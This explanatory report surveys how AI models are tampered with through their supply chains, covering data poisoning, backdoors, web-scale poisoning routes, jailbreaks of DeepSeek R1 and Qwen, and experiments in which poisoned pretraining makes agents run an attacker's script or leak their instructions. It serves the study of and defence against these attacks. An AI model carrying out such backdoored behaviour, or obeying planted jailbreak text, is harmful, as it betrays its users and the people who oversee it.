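# Whether vulnerabilities in AI models can be reduced by changing development and supply-chain practices

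## How is an AI model made, and where can it be tampered with?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that other people adapt to many uses. Chatbots, coding assistants and a growing number of military systems are built on foundation models. A model's behavior depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that a training program adjusts using examples. Few of the people who use a foundation model had any part in building it. They get it through an AI supply chain, which consists of the data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services that go into an AI system. Somebody could alter the model at many points in this chain without the user's knowledge.

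*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides attacks that tamper with AI models by their aim. Sabotage makes a model worse at its work, and ordinary performance tests tend to reveal it. Subversion makes a model serve the attacker, often only in certain situations, and a subverted model can pass every test its owner runs. Armed forces mostly buy their models rather than build them, so it matters a good deal to them whether developers could prevent subversion by building and delivering models differently.

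### From web crawl to military system

Most developers keep their methods private. Even an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, usually comes without its training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, is an exception. With *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), it published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) for language models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, so outsiders can trace every stage of the models' development.

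The raw material came mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 of its snapshots. Anyone who can publish a page or upload code to a public repository can put text where such a crawl may collect it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that this attack needs no access to the developer. But an outsider cannot control whether the text survives filtering, enters the final selection or has the intended effect.

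The team then filtered the text. Simple rules removed spam and adult sites, documents of extreme length, pages full of symbols and non-English text, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages reduced these to 9.7 billion. Small classifier programs sorted the remainder into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and the team drew more heavily on the better grades, repeating the best documents up to seven times. These steps were designed to catch junk, so a well-written malicious page could pass them. An attacker would gain little from posting a thousand identical copies of a text, because only one would be kept, but a single text graded as high quality may be repeated several times in the training data. An insider who writes or runs the filters could also let chosen material through.

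Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the training program adjusts the model's weights to predict the next piece of text. The Olmo mixture held 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from 3.87 billion documents. About 76% of the tokens came from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from computer code. Pretraining and the two shorter stages that followed took about 47 days for the 32-billion-parameter model, on up to 1,024 processors. One of the shorter stages used 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The team labels more than half of that text synthetic, and it includes reasoning written by Google's Gemini and other developers' models, so the supply chain of one model includes several others. To interfere during these weeks, an attacker must be an employee with access rights to the training machines or an intruder who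 has stolen such rights. Either could change the filtered data, the training code or a saved checkpoint.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent by training it further on smaller, selected data. For Olmo, this took about nine days. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from rewards for its own good answers. Commercial developers get most of this data from private sources and often pay contractors to write or rank answers. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists tampering with annotations and labels as a supply-chain threat. Banerjee and Aarne think poisoning at this stage usually requires an insider but may succeed more often, because an insider can study the filters and companies probably vet this data less strictly than text from the open web. No insider is needed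 if a product learns from its users' ratings, because a group of outsiders could reward bad answers until the model gave more of them.

The developer then packages the weights with a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and often makes a compressed copy that stores the weights less precisely. Some developers upload the files to a host such as Hugging Face, while others keep the weights and sell access through a cloud service. Someone who steals a developer's password, or a dishonest employee of the host, could replace the model with one they trained separately. A stranger could upload a doctored copy under a familiar name. Some file formats can also carry conventional malware that runs when someone loads the model.

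Adaptation gives more people the chance to change a model. A contractor or user may fine-tune it, which means training it further on specialised data, or attach an adapter, a small file of extra weights. In 2024 the contractor Scale AI fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 into a military version. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* mentions military doctrine and international humanitarian law among the training material, and DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) reported that officials were trying it on classified networks for work such as combat planning. More recently, EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center Collaborate* described how the company fine-tuned an open-weight model on US Army data to run on machines with no connection to outside networks. Such isolation keeps intruders away from the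 finished system but does not protect against changes that somebody made before the model arrived.

Closed models also pass through intermediaries. Anthropic's Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through Palantir's software platform and Amazon's cloud, according to Fortune (2026). *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists model developers, cloud providers and the chipmaker Nvidia among the firms that signed in May 2026. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the department was preparing to replace Anthropic altogether and had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use. The department may later do more of the adaptation itself. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to train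 copies of commercial models in accredited data centres, where company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with a security clearance. These copies would still carry the effects of the company's own pretraining and post-training.

Banerjee and Aarne also assess who might want to interfere. They consider states the most likely attackers, given their money and strategic motives, although a state that gets caught risks retaliation. They rate insiders as moderately likely attackers. Insiders include foreign recruits, employees with a grievance, and executives, who can often override the controls that bind everyone else. Terrorist groups might try, mostly by crudely poisoning public data. An AI agent with goals its developers did not intend could tamper with its successor's training, and it might have ample opportunity, since AI companies already use models to write code and aim to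 automate research. Banerjee and Aarne set criminals aside because theft and extortion pay better. That seems right for hidden changes in behaviour but less so for infected model files, which are as useful to a thief as any other malware. A military buyer also has to consider the supplier, which might alter its own product for its own reasons or on its government's orders.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

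The US standards agency, NIST (2025), distinguishes two ways of corrupting a model during development. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or modifies training examples, while in model poisoning, the attacker directly controls the model and its weights. Either can produce a backdoor, or trojan, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present, such as a word, a pattern or a situation. IARPA's *TrojAI*, the page of a US intelligence research programme on detecting such attacks, gives the example of a model that sorts soldiers from civilians by their clothing but treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

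The classic demonstration, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), considers a dishonest supplier. A user sends a network design and training data to an outside trainer, gets weights back, and accepts them if their accuracy on a private test set reaches a threshold, a*. The trainer therefore looks for weights that reach a* on ordinary inputs but give a different label from an honest network's on every input x for which P(x) = 1, where P(x) is 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Since the user's test set contains no triggers, a good score is no evidence about how the network labels inputs with the trigger.

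Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of US traffic signs, classed as stop, speed limit or warning signs. They copied training images, pasted a mark the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) onto the sign in each copy, and labelled the marked stop signs as speed limit signs. Then they trained one network for each mark.

| Network | Average accuracy on clean images | Marked stop signs classified as speed limits |
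|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The last column gives the attack success rate, the share of trials with the trigger in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The averages make the attack look somewhat better than it was. With the bomb as trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that a buyer who checked each class might have noticed.

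A backdoor can survive when a buyer retrains part of a model on clean data. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on US traffic signs and retrained it on clean images of Swedish ones. It then classified 74.9% of clean Swedish images correctly, but only 61.6% of images with the trigger. A network retrained from a clean US one scored 72.7% and 70.2%. When the researchers amplified the trigger-sensitive neurons twentyfold before retraining, accuracy on triggered images dropped to 45.1%, and accuracy on clean images also fell somewhat. The retraining changed only the final layers, a common practice at the time, and those neurons were in an earlier layer. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive retraining of the whole network. The attacker also controlled the whole training process, which is a much stronger position than being able to plant pages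 on the web.

### Why reading the weights does not help

In ordinary software, programmers write each rule in code. A reviewer who distrusts a driving program can search it for a rule about yellow squares, compare this month's version with last month's, and ask who made each change. The reviewer may miss the rule, but it is there in the text. A poisoned sign classifier consists of numbers that differ slightly from those that untampered training would have produced, with no written rule to find. Gu and colleagues did find groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger, but they did so by comparing the network's activity on images with and without it, which requires already having the trigger.

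Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, describe a second difference. With ordinary software, an independent party can often detect tampering by rebuilding a program from its source and comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. Training does not repeat so exactly, because processors add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding errors. These differences grow over millions of steps, so two honest runs end with different weights. A matching hash therefore shows that the buyer received the file the developer sent, but not how the developer made it.

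Clumsy changes to finished weights leave traces. Banerjee and Aarne give the examples of setting weights to zero and adding random noise, which make a model's errors jump compared with those of its saved checkpoints. Poisoned training examples leave no comparable trace, because they enter the weights by the same process as everything else the model learns.

### Attacks on a sound model

Tampering differs from attacks on a model that reached its user intact. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model ignores its safety rules. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will process. Before BadNets, other researchers had designed stickers that made an intact network misread a stop sign. They had to search for a pattern that happened to fool the network, whereas an attacker who poisons the training data can choose almost any mark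 and train the network to respond to it.

Remedies for tampering during development may not prevent attacks through a finished model's inputs, and vice versa. A perfect record of the training data does not stop a jailbreak, and Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if somebody solved the problem of deceptive inputs. The same malicious web page can serve both kinds of attack, because it can inject instructions when an assistant opens it and poison the next model when a crawler collects it for training.

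### Three meanings of "structural"

Writers who call these weaknesses structural can mean quite different things, and each meaning implies a different kind of remedy.

The risk may be inherent in learning from examples. A network that can learn that an octagon means "stop" can learn in the same way that a yellow square means "speed limit". Gu and colleagues remark that "treating such inputs specially is within the intended use case of a neural network". If the risk is inherent, a more careful supplier can make an attack less likely but cannot make a model immune. Immunity would require a different way of learning, such as a certified defence, which is a training method with a proof that poisoned examples, up to a stated number, cannot change a given output. Without such a method, users could restrict what a model may do or avoid using learned models for some tasks.

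Vulnerabilities may also come from training on more data than anyone can vet. IARPA calls the vast public data sets of modern AI "impractical to secure or monitor". A person who spent one second on each document in the Olmo mixture would need more than 120 years, working nonstop. Developers could change this by using less data, taking it from selected sources, or keeping its provenance, a record of where data or a model came from and what was done to it. They could also filter more strictly, but would then lose some clean data. At a false-positive rate (the share of clean items that a filter wrongly flags) of 1%, a filter would discard almost 39 million clean documents from the Olmo mixture. Training on less data may also make a model less capable.

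Vulnerabilities may also come from lax handling of files, staff and suppliers. The remedies resemble those of ordinary computer security and include background checks, digital signatures, file formats that cannot run code, and an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components and their origins. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) and partner agencies from seven other countries advise buyers to write many of these remedies into contracts. A developer might also offer attestation, signed evidence that a stated program ran on a stated machine with stated inputs.

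More than one of these explanations can be true at once, as they are in BadNets. The network could learn the false rule because it learns from examples, and the opportunity to teach it that rule arose because nobody checked the supplier. Scale played no part. If the trainer had been required to hand over the data it really used, one person could have looked through the 8,612 images in a day or two and seen the stickers.

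## Can outsiders get harmful text into training data?

The BadNets researchers, like most who followed them, put poisoned examples directly into a training set and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider who can only publish on the web could get such examples into a training set.

### Expired domains and timed edits

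Some image collections are too large or too legally awkward to distribute as files, so their makers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and serve any image to people who download the collection later. At 2023 prices, $60 a year bought control of about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of a collection called LAION-400M. Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains for each of ten collections and answered every request with an error message. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection. Attacks meant to make the model mislabel a particular image succeeded 60% of the time.

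Outsiders could also get harmful text into training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but AI developers work from snapshots of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia takes on a known schedule. A malicious edit stays in a snapshot permanently if it is live when the snapshot reaches the article. An attacker therefore has to make the edit before that moment, but late enough that nobody reverts it first. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit records that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in a snapshot. Estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and rate limits would keep a real attacker's success rate well below these estimates.

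They also searched two image collections for signs that somebody had already used the lapsed domains. The closest thing they found was a domain speculator who served advertisements.

In response, the makers of six collections now supply a hash of each image, so a user can discard any image that has changed. Carlini and colleagues added this check as an option to the most popular download tool. The check also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their originals, since site owners often resize or re-encode their pictures. Three large collections that appeared after the warning had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed taking snapshots of articles in a random order, or adding a delay during which trusted editors' corrections could still be included. Wikimedia, which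 runs the site, acknowledged the weakness. Neither hashes nor a delay would work for Common Crawl, because nobody holds a trusted original of each page and no editor reviews the changes.

### From a comment to the corpus

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's pretraining data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at the ordinary web pages that supply most of the rest. Strangers can add text to many of them through comment sections. Graf and colleagues treated the chance that such a comment ends up in the training data as a product of three probabilities:

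P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid defacing real sites, they worked on stored copies, swapping existing comments for their own, which were questions with answers of about 37 words in total. They then ran the pages through the tools that the Olmo team had used. The program that strips menus and other clutter kept 71.9% of the comments. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols passed 28.8% of the remaining pages, a test for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. Together the filters let through 5.5%, so the estimate is

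0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

In an earlier experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to try 250 ÷ 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. Most of these attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who could recognise suitable pages in advance would need to post only about 6,300 comments.

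In other ways, the estimate makes the attack look easier than it is. The 3.4% includes sites that require an account. In a larger count by the same team, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let people post without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would have to try more than 800,000 pages at random, though the number of comments posted would stay about the same. Spam filters and moderators, which a scan of stored pages cannot detect, would increase both the pages tried and the comments posted. The sample also came from a single snapshot, and a developer who merges many snapshots and removes near-copies may keep an older version of a page, from before the comment appeared. Even so, commercial spam software can easily post a few thousand comments, or a few tens of thousands.

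The Olmo filters keep or discard whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the article above it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had passed, but this didn't significantly improve the pass rate. An attacker therefore gains little from careful wording and has to rely on planting many comments.

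Outsiders can't get harmful text into training data through advertisements, even though anyone can pay to place one on thousands of sites. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages stored by Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Browsers fill these slots by running scripts after a page opens, but Common Crawl doesn't run scripts. When the researchers revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does, most advertisements appeared, but in sealed frames whose text the page's own code cannot read. The only text the crawler could read in the slots was Google's automatic suggestions and stray code.

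Some developers add another obstacle by having a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on pages that contained several kinds of poison. Trigger strings meant to unlock harmful answers survived in 6.7% of pages, and garbled text meant to teach a model to answer with nonsense survived in 1.2%. But claims that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3%. Rewriting thus removes much of the text that a conventional backdoor depends on but keeps most plain claims, because a paraphrase is meant to preserve meaning.

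### What the comments did to models

Harmful text in a corpus matters only if it changes the model. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on Olmo's web data, mixed with comments that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. The comments made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. For each pair of companies, they measured on 20 new questions how often the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the company the comments favoured than to the same answer with the names swapped. They measured this again after fine-tuning the models on clean chat and safety examples. Models trained without the poisoned comments scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points higher the poisoned models scored than an unpoisoned model of the same size.

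| Weights | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, even the smallest dose had a clear effect on the larger models. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect of the highest dose, and the two largest kept less than 15%. This is mildly reassuring for people who use finished assistants, but less so for anyone who builds on the pretrained model. The test had so few questions that differences of a point or two may be noise. The largest model tested is also far smaller than commercial models, so the share of the effect that remains might not keep falling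 as models get larger.

The doses were also large. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so 0.001% of the largest model's data is about 520,000 tokens, or 10,000 comments. Poisoning the same share of Olmo's 5.9 trillion tokens would take more than a million surviving comments, so an attacker would have to post about 30 million. If the number of documents matters more than their share, far fewer would be enough. The experiment cannot separate the effects of number and share, because the larger models were also trained on more poisoned comments. Graf and colleagues have shown that a few hundred comments could plausibly enter a corpus, and that many thousands can shift a small model's preferences. Only the smallest model, at the lowest dose, was trained on as few as about 500 poisoned comments. Its preference rose by 3 points before fine-tuning and 1.8 after, but the test had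 too few questions to be sure that such small changes were real.

### The DeepSeek jailbreak

The best-known report of a successful attack concerns DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. A jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator had posted jailbreak prompts for more than 25 models on the code-sharing site GitHub. In early 2025, R1 dropped its restrictions when asked to look into what Pliny had written about "liberating" models and then liberate itself. The prompt worked without internet access, so Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) concluded in *Poison in the Pipeline* that DeepSeek had trained on the GitHub collection. Banerjee and Aarne cite only this post when they describe R1 as a successfully backdoored model.

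That goes further than the evidence. Figueroa and Pliny inferred the training from the model's behaviour without inspecting DeepSeek's data, and they report no control test. A simple one would be to run R1 offline and replace Pliny's name in the request with an invented one. If the invented name worked equally well, the request would be an ordinary jailbreak. If only Pliny's name worked, R1 must have learned something about Pliny, though possibly from social media posts and news stories about jailbreaking.

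The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* describes a similar episode in which Pliny jailbroke Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Pliny said the attack used the model's search tool to fetch text planted on the web months earlier. Some observers called this poisoned training data, but Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classed it as indirect prompt injection. The Qwen case doesn't settle what happened with R1, where an effect through training remains possible but nobody has demonstrated one.

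### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages and have few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) put the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles in a year. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented NewsGuard's finding as evidence that the network had contaminated training data. But many chatbots search the web before they answer, so the claims they repeated may have come from search results instead.

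Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. They put 13 prompts based on Pravda's claims to four chatbots with web search, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% linked to Pravda sites. Most of the answers with links disputed the claim or called it unverified. Nearly all the links came in reply to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories reputable outlets had not covered. They conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because their searches turned up little else. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim in order to debunk it.

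Their explanation for the links is convincing, since a link usually comes from a search. It is weaker as a case against deliberate manipulation, because a network that publishes millions of articles may well be trying to be the only source on obscure subjects. The test also used only 13 prompts on chatbots with search switched on, so it cannot show what the underlying models absorbed in training. Later evidence also concerns search. According to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), the British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models and found that about one in six of them supported claims from a different Russian outlet, which is under EU sanctions. Demos attributes this risk to false material that chatbots find on credible-looking sites while searching.

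*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, is the most direct attempt to trace the Pravda network's pages into training data. DFRLab found 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. If those 40,000 pages passed Olmo's cleaning and removal of duplicates at the average rate, about 1,500 would remain. That is more than the 250 that were enough to teach a model to react to a rare trigger, but changing a model's answers about a war that millions of other pages discuss is a different task.

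DFRLab could not test how Pravda pages affect a model, because the one it used, the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, has training data that end in December 2023, before most Pravda pages existed. Instead, it gave the model the opening sentences of older propaganda and checked whether it continued word for word. The model reproduced almost exactly a 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had stored that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to the Russian campaign Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Common Crawl had stored many pages from a Chinese network called Glassbridge without their text, because they load it with scripts, like the advertisements that Graf and colleagues examined.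 So DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" holds for RT, but the evidence on Pravda shows only that its pages were crawled.

### Harmful text that nobody aimed at a model

Harmful text aimed at people rather than models can also end up in training data. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) collected the malicious web addresses produced by four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The four models' outputs had 2,029 malicious domains in common. The study attributes this overlap to scam sites so widespread that any large web crawl would pick them up.

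The strongest evidence that outsiders have influenced commercial models through training concerns ordinary state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese-language part of an open training set with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of them in. Commercial models also completed distinctive phrases from the articles 3% to 10% of the time, which suggests that the articles were in their training data.

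To test for an effect, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, additional pretraining on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese, and these articles came last, so the same number scattered through a full pretraining run might have much less effect. With commercial models, the researchers could only compare answers in Chinese and English. Human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons, but this gap could have other causes. Waight and colleagues say that none of their six studies is decisive alone, and they believe the influence so far has been unintentional.

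Languages with little text online are more exposed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, a large open collection of web text for training language models. These articles made up 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in western China.

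## How much poisoned data is enough, and does it survive later training?

To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs to poison a far smaller share of the training data than the share of Uyghur-language data that comes from state media. How much text the attacker needs depends on whether a model responds to the share of its training data that is poisoned or to the number of poisoned documents. Larger training sets require more poisoned text if the share matters. If the number matters, the attacker needs no more documents than before and has more places to publish them.

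### Poison as a percentage

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison language models during pretraining and then follow them through post-training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and tested four attacks. Three were designed to make the model respond to a trigger, each in a different way: writing gibberish, repeating its confidential instructions, or complying with harmful requests. The fourth used no trigger and aimed to make the model favor one product over another, or one factual claim over another.

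After clean post-training, all the attacks except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts. Safety training stopped the models from complying with harmful requests, although the trigger often made them produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which had about 5% of the usual pretraining, were too weak to learn to comply properly when triggered.

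The gibberish attack still clearly worked when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned. For Olmo 3, which was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 59 million tokens and 0.1% would be 5.9 billion. The experiment could not show whether an attacker would need that many, because every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the share of poison and the amount always changed together.

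### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio commonly used to get the best model from a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as many tokens. They ran each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

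The attack was again meant to make the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the continuations' perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then visibly garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

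A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000. For the largest model, the share was

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share of poison with 250 documents | Average distance between poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million tokens |
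| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion tokens |

The title's "near-constant" is apt, because the experiment tested only three doses and shows only that the smallest sufficient number of poisoned samples lies between 101 and 250 at each model size. That number could have risen almost 2.5-fold from the smallest model to the largest without the experiment detecting it. But the training data grew 22-fold over the same range, so the number this attack needs is clearly not a fixed percentage of the training data.

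The older results fit this quite well when measured in tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a million tokens of poisoned data were clearly enough, but 100,000 were not. In the newer experiment, 420,000 were enough, but 168,000 were not.

Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German, on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. They resumed pretraining from its published intermediate checkpoints, using between 0.1% and 5% poisoned data. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. It made little difference whether they started from an early checkpoint or from one near the end of the original training, which had been trained on four times as much clean text.

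The model did need more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples from which the training program calculates one adjustment of the weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn a backdoor. This would help explain why diluting the poisoned data with clean text has so little effect. A poisoned document contributes to an adjustment however much clean text surrounds it, and training on clean text that never contains the trigger does little to make the model unlearn its response to the trigger.

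The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1, in its version with 8 billion weights, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, using data sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A formula fitted to the results gives the attack success rate for β poisoned examples among n:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, β must rise by ln(5/3) ÷ −ln(0.86), or about 3.4, to keep the success rate constant as n grows from 1,000 to 100,000. An attacker therefore needs three or four more examples when the data grows a hundredfold. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit about as well, so the exact figure means little, but the raw results also clearly show a weak dependence on n. When they taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to switch to German, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the data set held 1,000,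 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, mattered more. Lowering it to a sixteenth of its value raised the requirement from 20 examples to 90.

The backdoor created with 250 documents is only a nuisance, because it makes the model write gibberish after a strange phrase, which a user would notice at once. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model can follow instructions. They state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, since they did not show that the backdoor would survive realistic post-training.

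### Fading under clean training

Their own tests of whether the poison's effect survives later training gave mixed results. After Pythia had learned to switch to German almost every time, they trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack's success rate fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much clean training as the one before.

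Fine-tuning was better at removing backdoors. When all the poisoned data came at the start of Llama's training, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards removed nearly all of the backdoor. The researchers also fine-tuned Pythia on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. With GPT-3.5, 100 such examples reduced the rate to below 30%.

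That stand-in favours the defender, because its examples directly oppose the behaviour the attacker planted. A developer who does not know what a backdoor does cannot choose such examples. Ordinary safety training still opposes some backdoors, because it teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. This may be why Zhang and colleagues' attack to make models comply with harmful requests disappeared while their gibberish attack survived. Few developers train a model not to write random characters after a rare phrase.

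### A backdoor in a working agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested an attack that would be much more useful to an attacker and followed it through a complete training process. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then post-trained the models on unpoisoned data, using the same kinds of stages as Olmo's, to make them agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was supposed to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that script at any time without touching the model again.

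They compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, for example on a web page. The other was any file path containing the name of a certain company. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker need not do anything after the poisoning. The attack succeeded at nearly the same rate with paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents as with paths that did.

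Hu and colleagues ran each test request 32 times and counted a success if the agent produced the malicious command at least once. The table shows these results after all post-training, averaged over three training runs, beside the success rate per try from the paper's appendix.

| Weights | File path, at least once in 32 tries | File path, per try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, per try |
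|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The two ways of counting can give very different impressions. An attack that succeeds on 5% of tries has about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 independent tries (1 − 0.95^32). Hu and colleagues defend the larger figure by arguing that a deployed agent meets its trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for an attacker who can wait, especially as the agent works normally when the backdoor fails to fire. The figure per try is the better guide to the risk in a single operation.

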